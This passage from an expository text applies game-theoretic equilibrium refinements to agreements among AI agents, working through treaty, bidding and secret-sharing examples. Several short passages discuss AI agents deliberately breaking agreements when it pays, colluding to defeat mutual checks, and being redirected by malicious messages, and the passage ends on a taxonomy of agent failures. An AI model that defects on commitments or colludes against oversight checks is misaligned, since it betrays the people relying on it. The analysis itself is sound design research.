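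Without a treaty, each country gets 9.5. If all ten sign, each gets 50, but a country that leaves gets 81.5, because the other nine still cut 9 units each. With four members, each gets 14 but could get 15.5 by leaving. With three, each gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves. The largest stable treaty therefore has three members, and it achieves only about 12% of the possible gain. The limit would still be three members if there were a hundred countries.

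"Self-enforcing" covers only membership here. Barrett tests whether countries want to sign the treaty, and assumes that signatories do what it requires. A signatory of the three-country treaty cuts 3 units, but if it secretly cut only 1, it would get 13.5 instead of 11.5.

For the three parts buyers, mergers hurt outsiders instead of helping them. A buyer that leaves the grand coalition gives up 3 and gets −1 if the other two stay together, or 0 if they separate. So no buyer wants to leave under either expectation, and an equal division lies in both cores. But in the game that Chan's recipe produces for these worths, a buyer that stays in the coalition and secretly breaks the agreement gets 5.

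## Trembling-hand perfection and what it tests

Coalition-proofness and the tests for leaving a coalition treat every breach as deliberate. Selten's *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1975) introduced trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, in which each player takes into account that the others may make mistakes when carrying out their strategies. In practice the test mostly settles what players do when they are indifferent, although its name suggests that an agreement which passes can survive errors.

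### An agreement held up by indifference

In game C, breaking the agreement neither helps nor hurts an agent whose partner keeps it.

| Game C | Partner keeps | Partner breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Break** | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

"Both keep" is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent whose partner keeps the agreement gets 1 whatever it does. But suppose the partner breaks the agreement by mistake with probability ε. Keeping then yields 1 − ε on average and breaking yields 0.5ε more, so breaking is better even if ε is one in a billion.

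The other equilibrium, "both break", doesn't have this weakness. If an agent switched to keeping the agreement, its payoff would drop from 0.5 to 0, and a tiny chance that its partner keeps it by mistake wouldn't make up for that.

### Selten's definition

A strategy is totally mixed if it gives every available move some positive probability. Let s be a set of strategies, one for each player. It is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium if there is a sequence s¹, s², s³, … of sets of totally mixed strategies such that

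1. the sequence converges to s, and
2. each player's strategy in s is a best reply to the others' strategies at every point in the sequence.

In game C, a partner playing any totally mixed strategy breaks the agreement with positive probability, so keeping it is never a best reply. Therefore, no sequence satisfies the second condition for "both keep", and only "both break" is trembling-hand perfect.

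Selten's original formulation makes the mistakes explicit. Player i intends to play sᵢ, but with a small probability εᵢ it loses control and its move is drawn from σᵢ, a lottery that gives every move a positive probability. Its actual behaviour is (1 − εᵢ)sᵢ + εᵢσᵢ. The players choose their intentions knowing that everyone may slip in this way. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of such perturbed games as the probabilities of mistakes shrink to zero. In *Strategic equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) notes that the two formulations are equivalent.

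Selten wanted to define rational behaviour more completely. Nash equilibrium does not restrict what a player would do at points in the game that nobody expects to reach, so it allows empty threats. If every move has some chance of happening, players reach every point with positive probability and have to plan sensibly for all of them. But in a passage quoted in *Refinements of Nash equilibrium* (van Damme, 1991), Selten wrote that "there cannot be any mistakes if the players are absolutely rational" and proposed to treat complete rationality as a limiting case.

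Perfect equilibrium can also be justified without assuming that players make mistakes. *Lexicographic Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* characterises preferences under which it results from self-interested choice alone. A player with such preferences first compares its moves assuming everyone acts as expected, and considers less likely possibilities only to break a tie. In game C, an agent could therefore break the agreement even if it were sure that its partner would keep it, because breaking it is at least as good if the partner keeps it and better if the partner doesn't.

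The definition requires only one suitable sequence, and Weibull (2015) points out in *Lecture 4* that the mistakes in it need not be plausible. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens instead required robustness to every pattern of sufficiently small mistakes. They applied it to sets of equilibria because some games have no single equilibrium that meets this requirement.

### Which equilibria pass

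Selten proved that every finite game in which players never forget what they knew or did has at least one perfect equilibrium. Each perturbed game has an equilibrium, and some sequence of these equilibria must converge as the probability of mistakes goes to zero.

A strict equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is its only best reply, always passes the test. A player would lose a definite amount by switching, and sufficiently rare mistakes can't outweigh that loss. Both equilibria of game B, the joint bid, are strict. An agent should keep the agreement only if its partner keeps it with probability above 7/8, but along the sequence the chance of a mistake eventually falls below 1/8 and stays there, so keeping remains the best reply to a partner who means to keep. Perfection therefore doesn't help the two agents choose between "both keep" and "both break".

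An equilibrium can fail the test if a player would do equally well by switching to another strategy. A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy is never worse and sometimes better. Breaking is weakly dominated in game C. A perfect equilibrium can't contain a weakly dominated strategy, because along the sequence every combination of the others' moves has some chance of happening, including those in which the alternative is better. In two-player games, every equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies is also perfect.

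With three or more players it doesn't. Suppose agents 2 and 3 always do better by keeping an agreement, while agent 1's payoff depends on how many of them break it.

| Partners who break | Agent 1 keeps | Agent 1 breaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 5 | 0 |

"All keep" is a Nash equilibrium, and agent 1's strategy is undominated because keeping is better if both partners break. If each partner slips independently with probability ε, exactly one slips with probability 2ε(1 − ε), in which case breaking is better by 1, and both slip with probability ε², in which case keeping is better by 5. The expected advantage of breaking is therefore 2ε − 7ε², which is positive for any positive ε below 2/7. Breaking is also better if the partners slip at different rates, as long as both rates are small enough, so "all keep" is not perfect.

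This result depends on the mistakes being independent. If agents 2 and 3 ran on the same model and always made mistakes together, keeping would be agent 1's better move. Van Damme also uses correlation to explain why games with more than two players differ from two-player games. A strategy is undominated if it is a best reply to some totally mixed behaviour of the opponents, but that behaviour may be correlated.

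Agents might also find it too hard to calculate whether an agreement between three or more parties is trembling-hand perfect. *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard* (2008) proves that no fast general method can decide whether a given equilibrium of a three-player game is perfect, unless P = NP (every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve), and suggests that this difficulty is arguably a defect of the concept. The check is easy with two players. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists a sharper result by Hansen, that the three-player problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers. Finding a perfect equilibrium is a different task from checking a given one. According to *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (2014), approximating a perfect equilibrium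 is essentially as hard as approximating a Nash equilibrium.

### Mistakes at each step

In a game with several steps, a player might make a mistake by choosing the wrong plan for the whole game or by making a wrong move at one step. The normal-form version of perfection uses the first kind of mistake. For the sequential version, Selten treated each point where a player may have to move as if a separate agent controlled it. These agents share the player's payoff but make mistakes independently.

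The two versions can give different results. In an example from van Damme, agent 1 can do the last step of a job itself or hand it to agent 2. Either way, agent 1 gets 1 if the step succeeds and 0 if it fails. Agent 2 gets 2 if it does the step successfully and 1 if agent 1 does. In the normal-form version, "do it myself, correctly" is a single plan that guarantees agent 1 a payoff of 1. Handing the step over is weakly dominated because agent 2 might slip, so it can't be part of a perfect equilibrium. In the sequential version, agent 1 also has to consider its own later slips. If it expects to botch the step more often than agent 2 would, handing it over is the better choice, so the equilibrium with the handover is also perfect.

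The sequential version seems more natural for software that can fail at any step. Oddly, though, it lets a player choose a weakly dominated plan, as Blume and Meier (2019) observe in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*. Van Damme's alternative, quasi-perfect equilibrium, has each player allow for the others' future mistakes but not for its own. The differences arise only from special coincidences among payoffs, such as agent 1's two equal payoffs of 1. *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, by Pimienta and Shen, shows that the sequential version and quasi-perfection give the same equilibria for almost all payoffs.

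If slips are independent, a breach is also no evidence of what the player will do next. Suppose agent 1 can take a sure payoff of 2 or enter a game in which it must coordinate with agent 2. If they coordinate on agent 1's terms, agent 1 gets 3 and agent 2 gets 1. Agent 2's terms reverse these payoffs, and if they fail to coordinate, both get 0. In one perfect equilibrium, agent 1 takes the 2 because agent 2 would treat entry as an accident and insist on its own terms. But agent 1 would enter on purpose only if it hoped to get 3. An agent 2 that used forward induction, as in Catonini's examples, would infer this and accept agent 1's terms, so agent 1 would enter. The right prediction depends on how often agents enter by accident and how often on purpose.

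Van Damme warns that a small chance that some player has different payoffs can support equilibria that small random mistakes would eliminate. An agent that pursues somebody else's goal after reading a malicious message fits the model of a player with different payoffs better than that of a trembling one, because its wrong moves will be consistent rather than random.

### When costlier mistakes are rarer

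Since one sequence is enough, an equilibrium can pass the test because of mistakes nobody would expect. The next game adapts another of van Damme's examples. Agents 1 and 2 have a deal worth 2 to each. Agent 1 can leave to seek better terms, and agent 2 can give way or fight.

| | Agent 2 gives way | Agent 2 fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Leave** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Leave and bungle it** | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |

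If agent 2 is going to fight, agent 1 should stay, and if agent 1 stays, agent 2 loses nothing by planning to fight. "Stay, fight" is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Without the bottom row, the bungled exit, this equilibrium would not be perfect, because fighting would be weakly dominated. Adding the row makes it perfect, even though agent 1 would never choose a move that always gives it 0. Fighting is agent 2's best reply to agent 1's mistakes if they produce bungled exits more than half as often as clean ones.

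Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, proposed proper equilibrium to exclude such cases. A set of totally mixed strategies is ε-proper if, whenever one of a player's moves has a lower expected payoff than another, the player makes the worse move at most ε times as often as the better one. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper sets of strategies as ε shrinks to zero. If agent 2 fights, agent 1 loses 1 with a clean exit and 2 with a bungled one. Bungled exits must therefore be far rarer than clean ones, so fighting isn't agent 2's best reply and the threat fails. In the only proper equilibrium, agent 1 leaves and agent 2 gives way.

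Every finite game has a proper equilibrium, every proper equilibrium is perfect, and every strict equilibrium is proper. Van Damme also showed that a proper equilibrium of the normal form leads to a quasi-perfect outcome in every sequential game with that normal form, which narrows the gap between the two versions of perfection.

However, properness considers only the loss to the player who makes the mistake, so it doesn't protect the proposer in the bidding mechanism from a mistaken refusal.

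Proper equilibria of long games are hard to compute, partly because the standard method ranks all complete plans by payoff, and the number of plans usually grows exponentially. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026) reports that the general problem had been open for two decades. For two-player zero-sum games, *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) gives a fast, exact method for the version in which slips occur separately at each step.

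### Chan's fourth theorem

Chan needs perfection to handle mergers that gain their members nothing but still affect outsiders. In the earlier example, agents 1 and 2 get 0 in total whether or not they merge, while agent 3 gets 5 if they merge and 0 if they don't. Suppose also that all three agents together are worth 5 and every other coalition is worth 0. This partition function is weakly superadditive.

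Chan uses the same construction as for Nash equilibrium, and θ = 2 is again large enough. In the composite game that treats agents 1 and 2 as one player and agent 3 as the other, two of the pair's joint plans matter. The table lists the pair's total payoff first, then agent 3's.

| Pair's joint plan | Agent 3 plays "alone" | Agent 3 makes any other move |
|---|---|---|
| Both play "with each other" | 0, 5 | 8, −6 |
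| Both play "alone" | 0, 0 | 6, −6 |

Playing "with each other" always gives the pair more than any plan not in the table. "Alone" is strictly dominant for agent 3, and when agent 3 plays it, the pair gets 0 from either plan in the table. Both plans are therefore part of a Nash equilibrium, so agent 3 has no definite worth.

Suppose agent 3 makes one of its other three moves by mistake. It is then unmatched, so Chan's recipe pays each matched agent θ plus the size of its group. Agents 1 and 2 get θ + 2 each if they have merged and θ + 1 each if they have not, so merging earns the pair 2 more in total, whichever mistake agent 3 makes. If agent 3 makes a mistake with probability ε, the pair's expected gain from merging is 2ε, so merging is the pair's only best reply to any totally mixed strategy of agent 3. In the only perfect equilibrium, the pair merges and agent 3 gets 5, as the list of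 worths requires.

The same reasoning covers larger games. Splitting into smaller groups can at best match a coalition's own plan when nobody slips, and it is worse when an outsider is unmatched. Every coalition that faces outsiders therefore plays its own plan in any perfect equilibrium. (The theorem needs the same repair to the definition of superadditivity as Theorem 1, because the earlier counterexample works here too.)

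Chan's proof refers to "a unique trembling-hand perfect equilibrium in each composite game", which isn't quite right for the grand coalition. Its composite game has only one player, so no other player's mistakes can break a tie. In the example, the three agents get a total of 5 if they all play "all three", and also if agents 1 and 2 pair up and agent 3 plays "alone", so both plans are trembling-hand perfect. The theorem still holds because the coalition's total is the same under both.

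Agent 3's payoff of 5 also depends on what agents get after a mistake, which the list of worths doesn't specify and Chan was free to choose. If the recipe had rewarded matched agents for being in smaller groups, agent 3's mistakes would have favoured staying separate, and agent 3 would have got 0 in the perfect equilibrium. This doesn't affect the theorem, which requires only that some game produces the right worths. But if two actual agents gained nothing by merging, one couldn't use the theorem to predict whether they would merge without knowing how a third agent's mistakes affect them.

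### Slips inside a coalition

In the composite game, the pair trembles as a unit, meaning that it intends one of its 16 joint plans but carries out another by accident. The pair and agent 3 must each allow for the other's slips. But agent 1 never has to consider what happens if agent 2 slips, because neither is a separate player.

Trembling-hand perfection does not test the grand coalition's plan against any mistakes, however damaging. The three parts buyers are worth 9 together. If one of them plays "alone" by mistake, it gets 2θ + 1 and the other two get −3θ each, so the total falls to 1 − 4θ. This is −7 for θ = 2 and −3,999 for θ = 1,000. Chan's construction works for every θ above a threshold, so the coalition's plan remains trembling-hand perfect in the composite game even when one member's mistake would wipe out the gains from hundreds of successful rounds.

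Implementing a coalition's worth in perfect equilibrium is therefore not evidence that the coalition survives its members' execution errors, even extremely rare ones.

### Agreements among separate members

One could instead let the members act and make errors separately, and check whether their agreement is a perfect equilibrium of that game. If the coalition creates value, the agreement is not a perfect equilibrium, for much the same reason as with Nash equilibrium.

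If a game implements a list of worths in trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, every perfect equilibrium among the separate members gives them only their separate worths. The agreed moves would give them more in total, so those moves can't be a perfect equilibrium. The same holds for proper equilibrium.

Game C implements worths in perfect equilibrium, although it implements none in Nash equilibrium. Its only perfect equilibrium gives the separate agents 0.5 each, and the pair gets 2 when it acts as one player. The agreement to keep adds 1 to the total, and neither agent gains by breaking it. But each agent is indifferent between keeping and breaking the agreement, so the smallest doubt about its partner makes breaking it the better choice. In such an implementation, the agreement of a grand coalition that creates value can be at most a non-strict equilibrium like this one, because a strict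 equilibrium would also be perfect.

In Chan's constructions, the members have even less reason to keep an agreement, because "alone" remains strictly dominant for each of them when the worth function is only weakly superadditive.

A small penalty would repair the agreement in game C. If a lone breaker got 0.9 instead of 1, "both keep" would be a strict equilibrium and therefore perfect. But "both break" would also be perfect, as with a moderate fine in game A.

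## Errors that do not vanish

An agreement can pass the trembling-hand test even if it holds only when mistakes are extremely rare. Real agents' error rates don't fall to whatever level an agreement needs, so it matters how high the error rate can be before the agreement fails.

In game B, the joint bid, keeping the agreement is best as long as the partner fails with a probability of at most 12.5%. In general the limit is L/(L + G), where L is what an agent loses by breaking when its partner keeps (1 in game B), and G is what it gains by breaking when its partner breaks (7 in game B). If a complete bid brought each agent 8.001 instead of 9, L would fall to 0.001 and the limit to about one failure in 7,000. "Both keep" would still be a strict equilibrium, so it would still be trembling-hand perfect, and even proper.

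An agreement can also stop enforcing itself while it is still worth having. Suppose both agents in game B try to keep the agreement, but each takes small jobs by mistake 20% of the time. Each then averages 7.32, which is more than the 7 they would get if both always took small jobs. But an agent that deliberately takes small jobs while the other tries to keep the agreement averages 7.8. At any error rate between 12.5% and 25%, both agents would gain from an enforcer that prevented deliberate breaches, even if it could not prevent mistakes.

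### Larger coalitions

Now let n agents each write one part of the bid, which fails if any part is missing. A member that writes its part gets 9 if all the others write theirs and 0 otherwise. A member that takes small jobs gets 8 if all the others write their parts and 7 otherwise. Writing is best if the n − 1 others all succeed with a probability of at least 7/8. If each fails independently with probability ε, this requires

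ε ≤ 1 − (7/8)^(1/(n − 1)).

| Members | Highest tolerable error rate per member |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0.13% |

Beyond the smallest coalitions, the limit is roughly 13.4% divided by the number of partners. "All keep" is a strict equilibrium in every row.

Game theorists have long compared equilibria by how much doubt they withstand. *Playing it Safe* (2023) explains one such comparison, risk dominance, for symmetric games with two players, two moves and two equilibria in which both players make the same move. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose move is better for a player who thinks the other equally likely to make either move. In game B, an agent with that belief expects 4.5 from keeping and 7.5 from breaking, so "both break" is risk-dominant although "both keep" pays more. *Playing it Safe* also recounts a 1993 result by Hans Carlsson and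 Eric van Damme, who showed that if players see the payoffs with a little noise, step-by-step elimination of dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise vanishes.

Rare mistakes can have the same effect in a large population. Suppose 80 agents meet in random pairs to play game B, and each normally plays its best reply to what the others have been doing. If everyone is keeping, just over ten simultaneous mistakes make breaking the better move, but once everyone is breaking, it takes about seventy to make keeping better again. As mistakes become rarer, the population therefore spends nearly all its time at "all break". *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (2015) finds the opposite when groups of agents can revise their moves together, because a pair can then switch directly to the better equilibrium.

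In larger groups too, an equilibrium is p-dominant if each player does best to play its part whenever it thinks the probability that all the others will play theirs is at least p. "All keep" is 7/8-dominant in the bidding game and "all break" is 1/8-dominant, whatever the number of members. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) describes 1/2-dominance as one way to extend risk dominance to many players. Since p applies to the others jointly, a designer still has to work out how likely they are to all play their parts.

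### Shared errors

The table multiplies the members' success rates, which is right only if their failures are independent. Agents that run on the same model or servers may fail together.

When a coalition needs every member, it does better if their failures coincide. If five members each fail 5% of the time, independent failures leave the bid complete only 77.4% of the time. Each member's four partners all work with a probability of 81.5%, which is below 7/8, so the member would take small jobs. If all five fail at the same moments, the bid is complete 95% of the time. Members' incentives are then safe at any error rate, because a member's choice makes a difference only when everyone else is working too. The worst pattern is failures that never coincide, which lowers the tolerable error rate for five members from 3.3% under independence to 3.0%. Assuming independence is therefore fairly cautious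 when every member is necessary.

Assuming that failures are independent is risky for a coalition that relies on backups. Suppose a bid needs only four of its five members' parts, and each member fails 5% of the time. The bid succeeds 97.7% of the time if failures are independent and 95% of the time if all five members always fail together. If failures always hit two members at once, with each pair equally likely, the bid would succeed only 87.5% of the time.

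If failures are independent, one spare member also raises the highest error rate at which writing is still the best choice from 3.3%, when all five parts are necessary, to almost 20%. This assumes that a member who drops out gets no share of the bid. If it could still claim a share, it would have a reason to leave the work to the others, because its own part would matter only when exactly one of them had failed. At a 5% error rate, that happens 17% of the time.

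*AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of autonomous agents, has several agents carry out the same high-risk task so that they check one another. It assumes that 12% of agents are willing to defect and models the number of colluders in a group with a binomial distribution, which treats the agents as independent. Colluders defeat the check if they form a majority. The chance of that is 4.0% with three agents and 1.4% with five, and *AgentCity* recommends five. But if one operator runs all the agents in a group, so that either all or none are willing to defect, the chance is 12% regardless of the group's size.

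### Tolerating a number of faulty players

A designer who doesn't know the error rates can instead assume a limit on how many members fail. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, supposes that at most k players are faulty and that nobody knows which ones they are or what they will do. A set of moves is a k-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium if each player's move is a best reply whatever any k or fewer of the others do, while the rest play their assigned moves. When k = 0, this is Nash equilibrium. When k = n − 1, where n is the number of players, each player's move must be a best reply to anything the others do.

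When every part of the bid is necessary, "all keep" fails this test for k = 1 however many members there are, because one faulty partner makes small jobs the better choice. It passes when four parts out of five are enough.

Good incentives don't guarantee a good result. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is always a best reply. Yet a single faulty player who bids too much can win the item instead of the player who values it most. For a mechanism to implement a planner's goal, Eliaz therefore also requires that the outcome still be one the planner wants after any k players have departed from the equilibrium.

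One of his examples is a prize that should go to whoever values it most. The players know who that is, but the planner doesn't. Each player would most like to win. Otherwise, they want the deserving player to win, and they would rather the prize go to nobody than to anyone else. With five players and at most one fault, the rules work as follows.

1. Each player names a winner. If at least four name the same player, that player gets the prize.
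2. If exactly three agree, their choice wins unless the other two both name the same player from outside their own pair.
3. In most other cases, the planner keeps the prize.

A single faulty player can't overturn a truthful vote by the other four. Two dissenters can overturn a vote of three, but at least one of them isn't faulty. That player has no reason to dissent from a truthful majority, because it can't give the prize to itself or to the other dissenter.

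Eliaz's main theorem shows that a planner can achieve any goal that satisfies two conditions, even if up to k of the n players are faulty, provided that k < n/2 − 1. The first condition is that the planner must accept any outcome that at least n − 1 players rank first. The second, k-monotonicity, applies when a change in preferences makes the planner stop wanting an outcome. There must be some alternative that at least k + 1 players used to rank no higher than that outcome, and that at least one of those players now prefers to it. The bound on k means that the theorem needs at least five players to tolerate one faulty player, seven to tolerate two, and nine to tolerate three.

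The theorem has several limits. The players must know one another's preferences. The mechanism may have other Nash equilibria with bad outcomes, which Eliaz considers unstable because they depend on players guessing one another's beliefs about faults. A mechanism built for k faults may also fail if everyone knows that there are at most k − 1. Enforcement is also external, because the planner must be able to carry out whatever outcome the rules prescribe.

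Gavan and Penta (2025), in *Safe implementation*, keep ordinary Nash equilibrium but require that the result be acceptable after up to k deviations. The acceptable outcomes can include more than the ones the planner wants. This requirement limits punishments, because a penalty that deters deliberate breaches may also follow an innocent mistake. In their example, a competition authority wants to open three national markets unless all three firms prefer the status quo. When demand is high, it can prevent the firms from colluding to keep the status quo only by threatening to let one of them go bankrupt. But under the same rules, a deviation when demand is low could also bankrupt that firm, which is unacceptable in that case. The authority therefore has to give up the threat, and without it cannot open the markets when demand is high.

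Gavan and Penta show that the requirement is not very restrictive in some economic settings but is impossible to meet when players' preferences can vary widely enough, whatever equilibrium concept the designer uses. In *Safe implementation in mixed nash equilibrium*, Chopra, Gavan and Penta (2025) extend the approach to players who randomise and find a condition that is necessary and, under mild restrictions, almost sufficient.

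### Colluders and faulty members together

Some members may collude while others malfunction. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) separates the two problems. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no group of up to k players can make any member better off by deviating together. It is t-immune if no group of up to t players can make anyone else worse off. A (k, t)-robust equilibrium has both properties, and the k colluders must be unable to gain even with the help of the t others. Those t players may be broken, malicious or pursuing unexpected goals, so the definition also covers an agent that a malicious message has redirected.

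When all five parts of the bid are necessary, "all keep" is resilient to groups of any size, because no member can get more than 9. But it isn't 1-immune, since one faulty member leaves the others with nothing. If only four parts are needed, "all keep" is robust to one faulty member and any number of colluders.

Guarding against deliberate breaches can make an agreement more fragile. Suppose n agents each hold a share of a secret, such as the key to a pooled database, and need all the shares to reconstruct it. An agent that receives the others' shares and withholds its own learns the secret alone. In the protocol that Abraham and colleagues propose, the agents exchange new shares in every round. The shares encode the real secret with probability α and otherwise a dummy, which the agents can recognise only after combining the shares. If anyone withholds a share, the others stop for good.

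Suppose an agent gets 6 if everyone learns the secret, 10 if it alone does, and 0 if nobody does. If an agent that withholds its share has probability α of being the only one to learn the secret, withholding yields 10α on average, so no agent gains by it when α is at most 0.6. The protocol can resist coalitions of up to n − 1 agents. But it responds to a lost message as it would to a deliberately withheld share, so one execution error can permanently deprive the others of the secret.

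To tolerate errors, the agents can choose a code that lets them recover the secret from only m correct shares. The k colluders and t faulty members must not be able to read the secret by themselves, so m must be greater than k + t. They may also send false shares, and correcting k + t false shares takes 2(k + t) shares beyond the usual m, so the group's size n must be at least m + 2(k + t). Together, these conditions give n > 3k + 3t.

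The same bound applies to a broader problem. Suppose an agreement would be (k, t)-robust if a trusted mediator gave each agent private advice. The agents may be able to replace the mediator by exchanging messages. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) works out how many agents this takes. The last column below gives the smallest group that can withstand one self-interested deviator and one faulty member.

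| What the agents can use | Condition | Agents for k = t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages | n > 3k + 3t | 7 |
| Private messages, known payoffs and a joint punishment | n > 2k + 3t | 6 |
| Broadcasts to everyone | n > 2k + 2t | 5 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 5 |
| Cryptography and a trusted system of public keys | n > k + t | 3 |

A joint punishment is a set of moves by the other agents that leaves every deviator worse off than under the agreement. In the last three rows the replacement is approximate, so a deviator may still gain, but the agents can make that gain as small as they like. With fewer agents than a row requires, some mediated agreements have no such replacement, though others may have one.

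These results only preserve robustness that an agreement already has with a mediator. Joseph Halpern, one of the researchers, notes in his slides *Beyond Nash Equilibrium Solution Concepts for the 21st Century* that k-resilient equilibria generally don't exist for k above 1. Game A has none for k = 2, since it has no strong Nash equilibrium. The 2006 results also assume that messages arrive in synchronised rounds, which is unrealistic for agents on the open internet. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) reports a later result that agents can replace a mediator and resist k colluders without synchronised rounds if n > 3k and they have a joint punishment.

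### Errors that depend on their cost

Eliaz and Abraham and colleagues make no assumption about what faulty players do. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey took a different approach in 1995 with quantal response equilibrium, in which every player makes mistakes and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Unlike Selten's trembles, these mistakes can be frequent, as *S Equilibrium* (2023) points out. In the most common version, the logit model, an agent with two moves makes the better one with probability

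1/(1 + e^(−λd)),

where d is the difference in expected payoff and λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the agent picks at random, and as λ grows it approaches a perfect best reply. In equilibrium, each agent responds in this way to the others' actual error rates.

In game B, keeping the agreement is better than breaking it by 8p − 7, where p is the probability that the partner keeps it. The equilibrium condition is therefore p = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(8p − 7))). If λ is above 0 but below about 4.57, the only solution has both agents breaking the agreement more often than they keep it. At λ = 4.57, an agent certain that its partner would keep the agreement would break it by mistake only 1% of the time. But each agent's errors make keeping less attractive to the other, which raises the other's error rate, and both rates settle at 2.8%. If the agents are slightly less precise, the error rates keep rising until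 the agreement collapses.

The agreement survives a fixed error rate of up to 12.5%, but only up to 2.8% if the error rate depends on incentives. With five members who must all keep the agreement, the limits are 3.3% and 0.5%. The feedback between errors and incentives requires that agents notice one another's errors and take less care when it benefits them less. An agent that misreads a file equally often whatever is at stake doesn't fit this model.

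The model also predicts frequent refusals in the bidding mechanism for dividing a coalition's worth, where responders get 15 whether they accept or refuse. An agent indifferent between two moves makes each half the time, at any λ. The proposer would have to offer more than 15 to have a good chance of agreement.

A designer who wants to use quantal response needs a value for λ, and *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) reports that estimates from people's choices may differ by an order of magnitude between games. An agent's precision in one task may therefore be a poor guide to its precision in the next. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) describes a common view that λ reflects experience and should rise as players learn, bringing play closer to Nash equilibrium. The agreement in game B may still fail, because that game has two Nash equilibria. According to *Predicting Human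 Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013), if one starts from random play and raises λ gradually, the logit solution leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in game B is "both break".

*M Equilibrium* (2018) objects that it is inconsistent to assume that players make mistakes in choosing moves yet predict everyone's error rates correctly. The logit formula also depends on how one lists the moves. If an agent has two equally good ways to break the agreement instead of one, its error rate at a given λ nearly doubles when errors are rare. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) relaxes the assumption behind this, that random influences on different moves are independent.

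### Preparing for the worst nearby behaviour

*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) defines a strategically robust equilibrium, in which each agent chooses the strategy with the best worst-case payoff when the others' behaviour can differ from their equilibrium behaviour by up to a set distance. This requires no count of faulty players and no theory of their mistakes. At distance zero it is Nash equilibrium, and at a large enough distance each agent maximises its guaranteed payoff. In game B, the simplest measure of distance is the probability that the partner does not play its part. By this measure, "both keep" is strategically robust up to a distance of 12.5%.

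The definition allows for correlated departures by several agents, so it suits agents with common weaknesses. Lanzetti and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists whenever the standard conditions for a Nash equilibrium hold, and that finding one in a finite game is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (2026) extends the concept to agents that control a system over time. In some of its simulations, agents that plan more cautiously do better even when nobody errs.

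However, a strategically robust equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium. In an example from Lanzetti and colleagues, a self-driving car approaches a family waiting to cross the road. In the robust equilibrium, the car slows down and the family waits. If the car were certain that the family would wait, it would do better to keep its speed. Such an agreement holds only among agents as cautious as the concept requires, and a more confident agent would break it on purpose.

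### Comparing the tests

The tests disagree about the five-member bid with independent errors at a rate of 5%.

| Test | All five parts necessary | Four parts enough |
|---|---|---|
| Trembling-hand perfection | Passes | Passes |
| Keeping is a best reply at a 5% error rate | Fails | Passes |
| Fault tolerance with one faulty member | Fails | Passes |
| (k, t)-robustness with t = 1 | Fails | Passes |
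| Logit equilibrium with a 5% error rate | Fails | Passes |

A designer who wants members to keep doing their parts when one of them fails needs Eliaz's fault-tolerant equilibrium. Protecting the payoffs of the non-faulty members as well requires immunity. Quantal response predicts how often agents will fail but offers no guarantee. None of these concepts makes the agreement in game A self-enforcing. Fault tolerance and robustness against even a single self-interested player both require a Nash equilibrium, which the agreement is not, and under quantal response each agent still breaks the agreement more often than it keeps it.

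How often a guarantee for a fixed number of faults holds also depends on the error rate and on whether errors are independent. Under Eliaz's theorem, nine players can tolerate three faults. If each player fails independently 5% of the time, more than three fail at once about 0.06% of the time. If all nine run on one model and fail together, the guarantee fails to hold 5% of the time, about eighty times as often.

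## How AI agents fail to keep agreements

Selten's trembles are unintended and independent across players, and they become ever rarer. The failures of real AI agents often lack all three properties. Suppose one of the three parts buyers has not sent its records by Friday. Its agent may have attached the wrong file, which is a slip. It may have decided on Monday to keep the records to itself, which is a planned deviation. Or it may run only when its owner types a message, so it could not have kept its promise on Friday without one. If all three agents run on the same model, they may all fail in the same way on the same day.

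| Kind of failure | Vanishingly rare? | Independent? | Unintended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | No | Only partly | Yes |
| Planned deviation | No, often common when it pays | No, copies of a model tend to choose alike | No |
| Promise the agent has no means to keep | No, it fails every time | No, every agent with the same set-up fails | Usually |
| Failure shared by copies of one model | No | No | Either |

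Slips and impossible promises are both execution errors, but they need different remedies. Higher stakes may make an agent more careful, but no incentive will enable it to keep a promise that requires a tool it doesn't have. Shared failures overlap with the other kinds, since copies of an agent can slip, cheat or overpromise together.

### Slips

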